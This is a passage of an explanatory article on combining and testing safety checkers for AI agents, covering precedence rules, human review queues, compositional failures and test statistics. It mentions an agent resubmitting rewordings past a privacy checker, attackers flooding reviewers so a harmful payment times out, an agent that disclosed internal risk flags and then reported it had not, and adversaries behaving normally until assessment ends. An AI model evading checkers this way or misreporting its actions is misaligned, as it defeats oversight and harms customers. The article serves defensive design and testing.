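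The number of attempts an agent gets needs a limit. Suppose the privacy checker misses 10% of improper texts, and its misses on different wordings are independent. An agent that submits up to five improper versions then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting one through. Two attempts are a sensible maximum, and the checker should see the rejected version next to the new one.

If the checkers disagree about a fact, the system gets it from whoever maintains it, such as the team that keeps the payee list, and reruns both checkers. The answer should include its source and date, since an outdated payee list may have caused the disagreement.

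The next step is a joint review, in which one reviewer, perhaps a larger model, receives the full effect record, both verdicts and the reasons for them. The reviewer looks for a version of the action that both owners would permit, or states exactly which rules clash. It should not be able to overrule an owner's denial, because that would make it a general checker whose mistakes override the specialists. Joint review also reveals the tenant's diagnosis to one more component, which is another reason to try the first two remedies first.

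For a true conflict, the company needs a precedence rule that both owners agreed on beforehand. The rule should be narrow, such as "a transfer may include only the details that the law requires", which settles one conflict and leaves the rest of the privacy rules intact. A broad rule such as "payments outranks privacy" would allow every diagnosis to be released.

The last resort is a person with authority over both domains, like a bank's accountable officer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving reviewers a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. To settle a dispute, reviewers also need to know the deadline and which repairs failed. If the same conflict is likely to return, that person's decision should become a precedence rule.

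### Payments that must carry personal data

Payments abroad create a conflict that rewording the note cannot remove. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 16 requires sender and recipient details to accompany a transfer, so that banks can screen the parties and investigators can trace the money. In June 2025, FATF (2025) announced a revision that standardizes these details, including name, address and date of birth, for cross-border person-to-person payments above 1,000 dollars or euros. The changes take effect by the end of 2030.

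Suppose the landlord moves abroad, so that the $1,200 rent falls under this rule. A privacy checker that forbids sending a customer's date of birth to third parties will deny the payment. If the agent removes the date of birth, the payments checker will deny the payment instead, so under deny-overrides the agent can never pay the rent.

FATF's (2026) draft guidance on the revised rule, open for comment until 21 August, shows how a company could write the precedence rule. Under the guidance, banks should send only the required details, limit their use to fighting financial crime, and record what they sent, to whom and when. The required fields are therefore sent under those safeguards, while the privacy checker keeps full control of the tenant's free-text note, which is not a required field.

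Withholding a detail doesn't always protect privacy, either. A date of birth helps a bank distinguish a customer from a sanctioned person with a similar name. FATF notes in the draft that respondents to earlier consultations said including it reduces false matches and manual reviews. Without it, more bank staff might read the tenant's file.

One possible fix in some payment systems is to send messages that carry only a reference to personal details stored elsewhere. FATF (2026) describes such messages in a question to the industry in its consultation memorandum. Fewer parties would then need to hold the details, but the sanctions checker would have nothing to screen unless somebody gave it access to them.

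If a country's privacy law still conflicts with Recommendation 16, the draft calls for the authorities responsible for each to resolve it, with their counterparts abroad if necessary. A bank with a specific conflict should ask its own authorities for guidance. No checker, and probably no compliance officer, has the authority to decide which country's law prevails.

### The dispute over Swift's records

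Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, faced such a conflict before anyone had agreed on a precedence rule. It stored every message for 124 days in two identical centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. The messages contained the names of payers and payees, and some types allowed free text. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed messages held in the American centre to search for terrorist financing. Swift negotiated some limits and complied. The press revealed the arrangement in June 2006, and in the inquiries that followed, Swift said it had so far complied with 64 subpoenas.

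Swift would have risked penalties in the United States if it had refused. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) that complying had violated European privacy law. Belgium's privacy regulator had already found that Swift was in "a conflict situation between American and European law", according to EDRi's *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws*. The transfers continued, and the Belgian government would not go to court to stop them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*.

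The dispute took more than four years to surface because the privacy authorities didn't know about the transfers. The group of central banks that oversaw Swift learned of them in 2002 but considered the matter outside its remit, and many of its members believed that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the privacy authorities. The equivalent for an agent is a privacy checker that never runs, which leaves no denial to settle.

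The Belgian regulator then carried out a longer review, which allowed a more detailed investigation and let Swift present its arguments, according to IAPP (2009), an association of privacy professionals. In December 2008, according to Swift (2008), the regulator concluded that the company complied with Belgian law and had been obliged to obey lawful American subpoenas. With a fuller record, the regulator reached nearly the opposite of its earlier conclusion. The record may not explain all of the change, since Swift had announced a redesign of its network in the meantime.

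That redesign repaired the action itself. From January 2010, messages within Swift's European zone stayed in European and Swiss data centres, so American subpoenas to the American centre could no longer reach them (Swift, 2010).

An agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in August 2010 and established a precedence rule. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that the agreement also allows binding requests for data stored in Europe, but excludes transfers under SEPA, the common system for euro payments. Europol, the EU's police agency, verifies the US Treasury's requests, and the Treasury may search the data only if it already has evidence of a link to terrorism.

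Representatives of two European data protection authorities take part in regular reviews. In *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the European Commission was satisfied overall but asked the Treasury to explain better how it keeps its requests narrow and to write procedures for reviewing how long it retains extracted data. A company's precedence rules need similar reviews, because a narrow exception can widen in use.

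### Two safety systems with opposite instructions

A precedence rule has to be the same for everyone who acts on it. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance systems, called TCAS, coordinated and told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

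The TCAS instructions were consistent with each other and would have separated the planes if both crews had followed them. The controller couldn't see those instructions on his screen, so he repeated his own. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the ground-based warning system. The German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition.

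In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Once a pilot reports following a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the manoeuvre is over. A later version of TCAS was also better at reversing its instructions when one of the planes moved the wrong way.

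TCAS had priority because it had fresher information than the controller and could give both crews compatible instructions, which doesn't justify ranking machines above people in general. An agent system also needs one component that has current information and can give compatible instructions. Suppose the privacy checker tells the agent to resend the rent without the note, while a reviewer tells the payment software to release the original. If both obey, the tenant pays twice and the landlord still reads the diagnosis. Only one component should issue the final instruction, and it has to cancel the old call before it sends a new one.

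### When each specialist has the last word

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proved that giving each specialist the final say on its own questions to avoid disputes can lead to a result that contradicts something all the specialists agree on.

Suppose the tenant pays "Northgate Services" with a note about her treatment. The payments checker knows that this is the clinic, but it wrongly assumes that a clinic may not receive treatment details in a payment. The privacy checker knows that the clinic may receive them, but it takes Northgate Services for a debt collector:

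| | The payee is the clinic | If the payee is the clinic, the note may go | The note may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments checker | yes | no | no |
| Privacy checker | no | yes | no |
| Who settles it | payments: yes | privacy: yes | both agree: no |

Each checker's answers are consistent with one another. The company lets the payments checker decide who the payee is and the privacy checker decide what the clinic may receive, and those two answers together permit the note. But both checkers judge that the note may not be sent. If the company respects that unanimous judgment, it ends up with three answers that cannot all be right.

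The problem is general. Call two questions connected if there are answers *p* and *q* to them, and a set *Y* of answers to other questions, such that *Y* is consistent with *p* alone and with *q* alone but not with both. In the example, *p* is "the payee is the clinic", *q* is the privacy rule and *Y* is "the note may not go". Dietrich and List's theorem covers sets of questions in which every pair is connected. No method of combining judgments can then do all of the following:

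- handle every combination of complete, consistent individual judgments and return a consistent result
- give at least two members the final say on at least one question each
- accept whatever all members accept

The proof assigns one specialist the answers *p* and *Y*, the other *q* and *Y*, and everyone else *Y* with either *p* or *q*. The group must accept *p* and *q* because of the specialists' rights, and *Y* because everyone accepts it, but the three together are contradictory. Replacing each checker with a team doesn't help, because the result also holds for groups. Reporting probabilities instead of yes or no doesn't help either.

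One way to avoid the clash is deference, where a member adopts the specialists' answers on their questions. A single such member is enough. If the privacy checker receives "the payee is the clinic" from payments before it judges the note, it will permit the note, and the unanimous objection disappears. Another way is for a member to hold no view that could clash with the others' answers on their own questions. Dietrich and List also show that the clash cannot arise if the specialists' questions are unconnected, but they consider this rare, and here the payee and text are connected by design.

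If none of these applies, the company has to give up either unanimity or someone's final say. Dietrich and List leave open which choice gives the right result more often, since that depends on how competent the members are. Suppose each checker is right 95% of the time on its own question and 60% on the other's, with independent errors. If each specialist settles its own question, a proper payment to the clinic is permitted in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of cases. If each checker instead judges the whole payment and both must permit it, the payment is permitted in only (0.95 × 0.60)², or 32%, of cases.

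The joint judgment stops more bad payments. If the payee is a debt collector, it lets the note through in 1.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the specialists' separate answers. But it blocks too many payments to justify this modest gain. It is better to have each checker answer only its own questions, to give the privacy checker the payee's identity first, and to treat a unanimous objection to the result as a reason for a joint review.

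### A checker that can ask

Even when checkers share facts well, some uncertainty remains, and the system has to decide when to involve a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* trains a small model, based on Qwen3.5-4B, to make this choice for each action. The model receives the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed call and any stored user preferences. It outputs a decision to execute, ask or refuse, along with a reason and, if the decision is to ask, the question.

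The model should ask before acting when a safety-critical argument is missing, someone's authority is unclear, or a large action cannot be undone. It should refuse actions that a user's approval would not make acceptable, such as stealing credentials or destroying audit records.

Let *p*<sub>E</sub>, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> be the probabilities that the model gives to execute, ask and refuse. It refuses if *p*<sub>R</sub> is the largest. Otherwise it computes

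*q* = *p*<sub>E</sub> / (*p*<sub>E</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>)

and executes if *q* is at least a threshold *τ* that the company sets. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, *q* is 0.67. The best-balanced threshold was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service, so the model would ask in the first and execute in the second.

A weakness of this formula is that *q* ignores *p*<sub>R</sub>. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, *q* is 0.91 and the action executes without a question, although the model's probability for refusal was almost as high. A company could fix this by also asking whenever *p*<sub>R</sub> exceeds a few per cent.

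The researchers labelled 9,203 steps with two language models and settled the disagreements themselves. They kept 1,436 steps for testing and held back an email service entirely, to see how the model would handle unfamiliar work:

| | Correct choice | Harmful actions refused | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, main test | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
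| Claude Opus 4.7, main test | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email service | 85.4% | 93.6% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was not trained on this labelling scheme, so its lower score partly reflects different criteria for when to ask. On the email service, it scored within five points of Safety Sentry. Unnecessary questions on that service rose from 5.1% to 16.5%, which is more useful for a builder to know because a new tool is likely to have the same effect.

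Two errors are relevant to disputes between checkers. In one, a colleague reported that the data protection officer had approved an administrator role, and the model carried out the request without confirming the approval. In the other, an agent proposed permanently forwarding all staff mail to an outside address. The model requested approval when it should have refused, and a hurried reviewer might have said yes.

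Stored preferences also go out of date. When the researchers added contradictory or superseded permissions to 100 test cases, the model carried out 12% of the actions it should have asked about first, up from 5.7%. If the tenant once let her agent mention her health to the clinic and later withdrew that permission, the system should delete the old entry instead of leaving the model to choose between the old entry and the new one.

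### How many disputes people can review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the checkers dispute 4% of them, and a person needs three minutes for each dispute:

10,000 × 0.04 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

If each person spends six hours of the working day reviewing, 400 disputed cases a day require four people. Three people can review 360 cases in their combined 18 hours, so the queue grows by 40 cases a day and reaches 200 after a working week. If automatic repairs and shared facts settle three-quarters of the disputes, five hours of reviewing remain each day, which one person can do.

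Unnecessary questions can outnumber real disputes. If the other 9,600 actions are all clear and a model flags 5.1% of them, reviewers get about 490 extra questions, which take more than 24 hours to review. At the 16.5% rate from the unfamiliar email service, the extra review takes 79 hours. Some questions can go to the customer instead. The tenant needs only a few seconds to say whether the landlord may know about her treatment, but she will stop reading the questions if there are too many.

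Even a team with enough hours in total can have long waits. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average wait is

*W* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that is occupied. With three-minute reviews, the wait is 12 minutes at 80% occupancy and 57 minutes at 95%. A company that needs answers within a few minutes therefore has to leave its reviewers idle for part of the day.

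When there isn't enough time to review every case, it is better to rank cases by how much each minute of review is expected to save than by order of arrival. A three-minute review with a 10% chance of preventing a disclosure that would cost $500 saves $50 on average, while one with a 40% chance of preventing a $25 late fee on rent saves $10. The late-fee case may still go first if the rent is due in ten minutes and the disclosure review can wait until tomorrow.

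A company with several reviewers can also use past decisions to estimate how likely each reviewer is to misjudge a given kind of case, then assign each day's cases to minimize the expected harm from errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Reviewers get tired and change their standards, so the company needs to update these estimates regularly. For disputes between domains, it also has to consider who has the authority to decide, because the most accurate privacy reviewer may have no right to decide about the payment.

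### What happens when nobody answers

Every request for review needs a time limit, or the agent may wait forever. Approving the action when time runs out is dangerous. With three reviewers, 40 disputed actions a day would go through unread. If 5% of them are harmful, reviewers would miss two harmful actions a day that a checker had already flagged. An attacker could make this worse by triggering hundreds of harmless disputes, then submitting a harmful payment and waiting for its review to time out.

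AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval on timeout for low-risk changes to an agent's setup, such as a small edit to its instructions. A team can reverse these changes, unlike the disclosure of a diagnosis. For approving single actions, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and monitoring the length of the queue.

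Denial is the usual safe default, but it can also block proper actions. If 38 of the 40 expired payments were proper, 38 customers' payments didn't go out, and some of those customers will owe a late fee. While the system waits for a reviewer, it can often prepare a better fallback than denial. For the rent, it can have every checker review a second version with the subject line "December rent". If no reviewer has answered an hour before the bank's cutoff, the agent cancels the disputed version and sends the one that every required owner has already permitted.

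## Testing the whole arrangement

The rent payment now passes through an effect record, a router, several checkers and a combining rule. A company can measure each part separately, but good scores for the parts do not guarantee a good result. Suppose the record lists an improper disclosure 95% of the time, the router calls the privacy checker 95% of the time, and the checker denies 90% of the improper texts it reviews. If the errors are independent, the arrangement stops

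0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81

or 81% of improper disclosures, which is worse than any of its parts.

Even this assumes that each part performs as well in the system as it did in its own test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely available safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations in one curated set but only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, at about the same false-alarm rate. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the best guardrail classified 79.9% of single actions correctly but did much worse on actions taken from full tasks with added hazards. Attaching it to an agent reduced unsafe completions only modestly and did not raise the share of tasks that the agent completed safely. This is probably because the details that mislead the agent also mislead the guardrail.

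### Safe parts that fail together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. A harness is the software around an agent's model, including its memory, instructions and tools. Some agents now update their harnesses automatically as they work. In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and another stores a bank account in memory. An existing rule lets the group use stored accounts. Neither update is harmful alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

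To find such cases, the researchers ran each request in four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with each update alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates present and its recorded behaviour tied the violation to the combination. For three updates, they ran all eight configurations and required the seven with fewer than three updates to be acceptable.

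| Test set | Pairs kept | Pairs that failed | Triples kept | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking part | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few to analyze | |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

No attacker was involved, and the updates came from ordinary methods for improving agents. The percentages don't estimate how often deployed systems fail. The AgentDojo cases all use variants of one request, a refund calculation, and only 11 different updates, so the 22 failures may have only a few causes. Two failures in 11 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 52%. The results establish that validating each update separately can miss real failures, including some that testing updates in pairs would also miss.

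Testing the whole system after each update is not enough either. One existing method did this and still missed 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a test observes only the combinations its runs trigger. Somebody therefore has to choose test cases that trigger the right combinations.

### Matched sets of cases

The four configurations translate easily into test cases for checkers. Instead of switching updates on and off, the tester changes one fact about the payment at a time:

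| Type of case | Payee | Subject line | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under payment rules alone | An account nobody has verified | "December rent" | Payments denies |
| Harmful under privacy rules alone | Landlord | "December rent" and the tenant's card number | Privacy denies |
| Harmful only in combination | Landlord | "Late because of chemotherapy" | Privacy denies |
| Harmless, same text | Clinic | "Late because of chemotherapy" | Permit |
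| Harmless, same payee | Landlord | "December rent" | Permit |

The landlord and the chemotherapy text each appear in a harmless case, so the system can pass the whole set only by judging them together. If it stops both single-domain harms but misses the combination, the checkers probably work within their own domains, and the fault lies in the information they receive or in how the system combines their answers. If it blocks the payment to the clinic, it is stopping health information regardless of the recipient. A system that denies everything would pass a test made up only of harmful cases.

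The owners of the effects should write down the correct decisions before the test, and agree on them where two domains meet. It helps to make the criteria factual. In their evaluation of data leaks, for example, Baek and colleagues asked whether an email contained an API key rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. With such criteria, the language model grading the runs agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of them in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

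### Why success and safety need one score

The same evaluation shows that a test measuring only task success can miss unsafe behavior. Its 12 tasks covered five kinds of risk: failing to recognize sensitive data, sending data to the wrong audience, breaking a stated policy, using more data than the task needs, and entering systems outside the task. Across both institutes, the three agents met every correctness criterion in 387 runs, but in 198 of those runs (51%) the agent was not fully safe. Some of these failures may have involved only unnecessary access to data, so the share of runs in which an agent sent data to the wrong person is probably lower.

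Measuring only safety is just as misleading, because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step, and excluded it from the safety score. For one agent on one set of tasks, they excluded 19.1% of the criteria this way. Another agent, asked to summarize a list of software issues and remove any secrets, read only the titles. The grading model treated this as a protective measure, but the human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never encountered the secrets.

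A run should pass only if the agent completes the task and handles the data properly. The tester should report separately how many runs never reached the risky step. In the tenant's case, the test should continue after the privacy checker's denial, and the run passes when the landlord has received the money with the subject line "December rent".

The agent's own summary is a poor source for these tests, as it was for the effect record. In one refund task, the agent told a customer about the company's internal risk flags, then reported that it had not revealed them.

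### Tracing a failed case

For each case, the log should show whether the system listed the right effects, called the right checkers, got the right verdicts and made the right final decision. A tester knows in advance what each step should produce, whereas someone investigating an incident has to work it out. When a step goes wrong, the tester can replace its output with the correct one and rerun the remaining steps.

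Suppose a test payment to the landlord has the subject line "December rent, Northgate's invoice came first", which reveals that the tenant is a patient at the cancer clinic:

| Step | Correct result | First run | Second run, with the record corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects listed | Transfer and disclosure of illness | Transfer only | Transfer and disclosure of illness |
| Checkers called | Payments and privacy | Payments and privacy | Payments and privacy |
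| Payments verdict | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Privacy verdict | Deny | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Final decision | Hold | Permit | Hold |

In the first run, the model that fills in the record did not identify Northgate as a clinic, and the privacy checker returned the wrong verdict. In the second run, the checker had the correct record but still returned "not applicable", because its instructions cover messages and files but not payments. This fault is separate from the error in the record. The final decision in the second run was correct only because the required-owner rule holds any payment whose disclosure has no permit.

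A tester who recorded only final decisions would have repaired the record and closed the case. The privacy checker would then have refused to judge any payment text, and the agent would have received no objection it could use to fix one. The log also shows when the arrangement succeeds by luck, such as when a false alarm from the fraud checker stops a harmful payment.

Logging many cases gives a score for each step on the inputs it actually receives. Those scores can replace the guesses in the calculation at the start of this section.

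### Choosing the combinations

Five domains form ten pairs and ten triples, and each may need several matched sets. Software engineers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they use combinatorial interaction testing to handle it. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most software failures depend on one or two conditions, fewer depend on three, and none that NIST has seen needed more than six. A tester can therefore cover every pair or triple of conditions and skip most of the larger combinations.

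The tool for this is a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every combination up to a chosen size. NIST gives an example with four yes-or-no settings, where 5 tests cover every pair of values and a complete test would take 16. For five domains, an action either has an effect in a domain or does not. Each of the ten pairs then has four possible settings, or 40 in NIST's count, and six actions are enough to cover them all:

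| Action | Payments | Privacy | Sanctions | Fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A complete test would take 32 actions. For harmless actions, the short list works well and shows whether the router calls the right checkers and whether any of them raises a false alarm. It works less well for harmful actions, because when an action breaks the rules of two domains, one checker's denial can hide another's miss. Each harmful combination therefore needs its own matched set, in which only the checker being tested has a reason to object.

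Varying only the domains is also too coarse a test. For example, the note "late, third cycle finished" reveals the tenant's illness if it goes to the landlord and an earlier note to him mentioned Northgate. The harm disappears if the note goes to the clinic, the earlier note is removed, or the text is changed to "December rent". Only two domains are involved, but the harm depends on the payee, the text and the history, so a tester should vary each of these, as well as the tool, as separate conditions.

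The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to *v*<sup>t</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the number of conditions, *v* the number of values each can take, and *t* the size of the combinations to cover. Adding a condition therefore adds few tests. Going from two values per condition to five multiplies the number of tests by about six for pairs and about 16 for triples, so it is better to group payees into a few types than to list them all.

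It is unclear how well NIST's finding applies to agents. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, triples failed almost as often as pairs, although the two samples are not strictly comparable. A language model's behavior also depends on wording, which no list of values can cover completely. Testing all pairs and the most plausible triples is a sensible start, but nobody has shown that it finds nearly all failures in such a system.

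One way to find gaps in a test set is to assume that the company has fixed everything the tests revealed, then search for what still goes wrong. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with three published test sets. They condensed each set into a short list of safety rules, gave the rules to the agents and had a language model generate new cases from realistic sequences of tool calls. Across 12 environments, the agents still acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases. This figure probably overstates what the original tests left out, because some agents may have failed to follow a rule that covered the case. The procedure is still a good check on a company's own test set.

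### How many trials are enough

Suppose the system handles every trial of one combination correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 60 trials, this gives an upper bound of 4.9%. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples without defects, lists the bounds for other sample sizes. After ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. After 300, it could be as high as 0.99%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes at least 299 trials per combination, so ten pairs need 2,990 trials, and ten pairs and ten triples need 5,980.

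Several complications raise these numbers:

- If the grader misses 10% of failures, ruling out 1% takes 332 clean trials instead of 299.
- If one failure occurs, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.
- If all ten pairs have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them passes 299 trials without a failure is 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, each pair needs 528 trials.

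Spreading 300 trials evenly over the ten pairs may miss a dangerous combination. If no trial fails, the average failure rate over that mix is probably below 1%, but each pair has had only 30 trials, so a single pair could still have a failure rate of 9.5%.

Repeating a case also gives weaker evidence than trying a new one. In Singapore's test environment, one of the three agents was fully safe in all 60 runs of the tasks Singapore had written. Its failure rate should be below 4.9% by the formula, but on the tasks Korea had written, the same agent in the same environment was not fully safe in 22 of 55 runs. The 60 safe runs were ten repetitions of six tasks, so they are strong evidence only about those six. A tester should therefore vary the names, amounts, wording and order of events from trial to trial, and repeat each case just often enough to notice when the system gives different answers.

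### When to stop looking for new kinds of failure

These calculations apply to combinations that somebody thought of. For the rest, a tester can sample realistic tasks and count how often a new kind of failure appears. The statistician I. J. Good's classic estimate of the chance that the next task fails in a new way is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If 1,000 test tasks produce 12 kinds of failure, and five of those occur only once, that chance is about 0.5%.

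Testers usually look at the results as they go and stop when the estimated probability of a new failure seems low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Under one of the paper's suggested definitions, a failure is new if none of the company's existing repairs would have prevented it. The method assumes that the test tasks resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. For example, a bank that has never offered its agent to business customers cannot yet sample their payments.

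### What the tests leave out

Some harms are too rare for any affordable test to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is uninformative. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 payments, a company would need about 300,000 clean trials. If its agents make 10,000 payments a day, that rate would mean about one failure every ten days. To catch or contain such failures, the company has to rely on complaints, audits of live payments and limits on the damage one payment can do.

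Tests that score each run separately also miss the payment date that depends on the tenant's treatment, because only comparing two runs reveals that harm. No finite test can rule out an adversary who behaves normally until the assessment ends, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### When to test again

Results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. A single addition can create many new combinations. If an agent has ten stored memories and ten tools, one new instruction can combine with them in 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 ways, counting at most one memory and one tool at a time. A company can't rerun everything after every edit, but it can match the retest to the change:

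| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new text field in an old one | Cases that use the tool, in every pair of domains it can affect |
| A new model for the agent, the record, the router or a checker | The whole set |
| A new rule or threshold for one checker | Every matched set that includes its domain |
| A sixth domain | Five new pairs and ten new triples |
| An incident or a new kind of failure | A new matched set built from it |
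| New kinds of customers or tasks | A fresh sample of realistic tasks |
| Training the agent on the checkers' verdicts | The checkers' recall on texts that the trained agent writes |

A new model calls for the whole set because the same agent can behave very differently on another model, as *AgentAssay* (2026) warns.

When a company changes a threshold, it can save work by replaying its logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, show when this is valid. If a stricter threshold would have changed nothing in a recorded run, the old result still stands. If it would have ended the run early, the log must show whether the harm happened before or after the step where the run would have ended. If the log records only that harm occurred, the company can't tell whether the new threshold would have prevented it.

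Replaying old logs is not enough when the agent may try again after a denial, as the tenant's agent does when it rewrites a subject line, because the logs don't show what the agent would have done next. In an experiment with an agent that ran computer commands, 7,200 logged runs were not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two rule changes. The researchers then restored the saved state at each point where the new rule would have refused a command, and let the agent continue from there. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. A company that wants to retest this way has to save those states from the beginning.

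Unannounced changes are the hardest to handle. Zhao and colleagues warn that old logs stop being representative if a supplier alters a tool or replaces the model behind an unchanged name. The log should record the exact version of every part where the supplier provides one. The company can also run 60 varied harmful cases every night, chosen from those that the system has always stopped. If a hidden change makes the system miss 5% of such cases, there is a 95% chance that at least one will get through on the first night.
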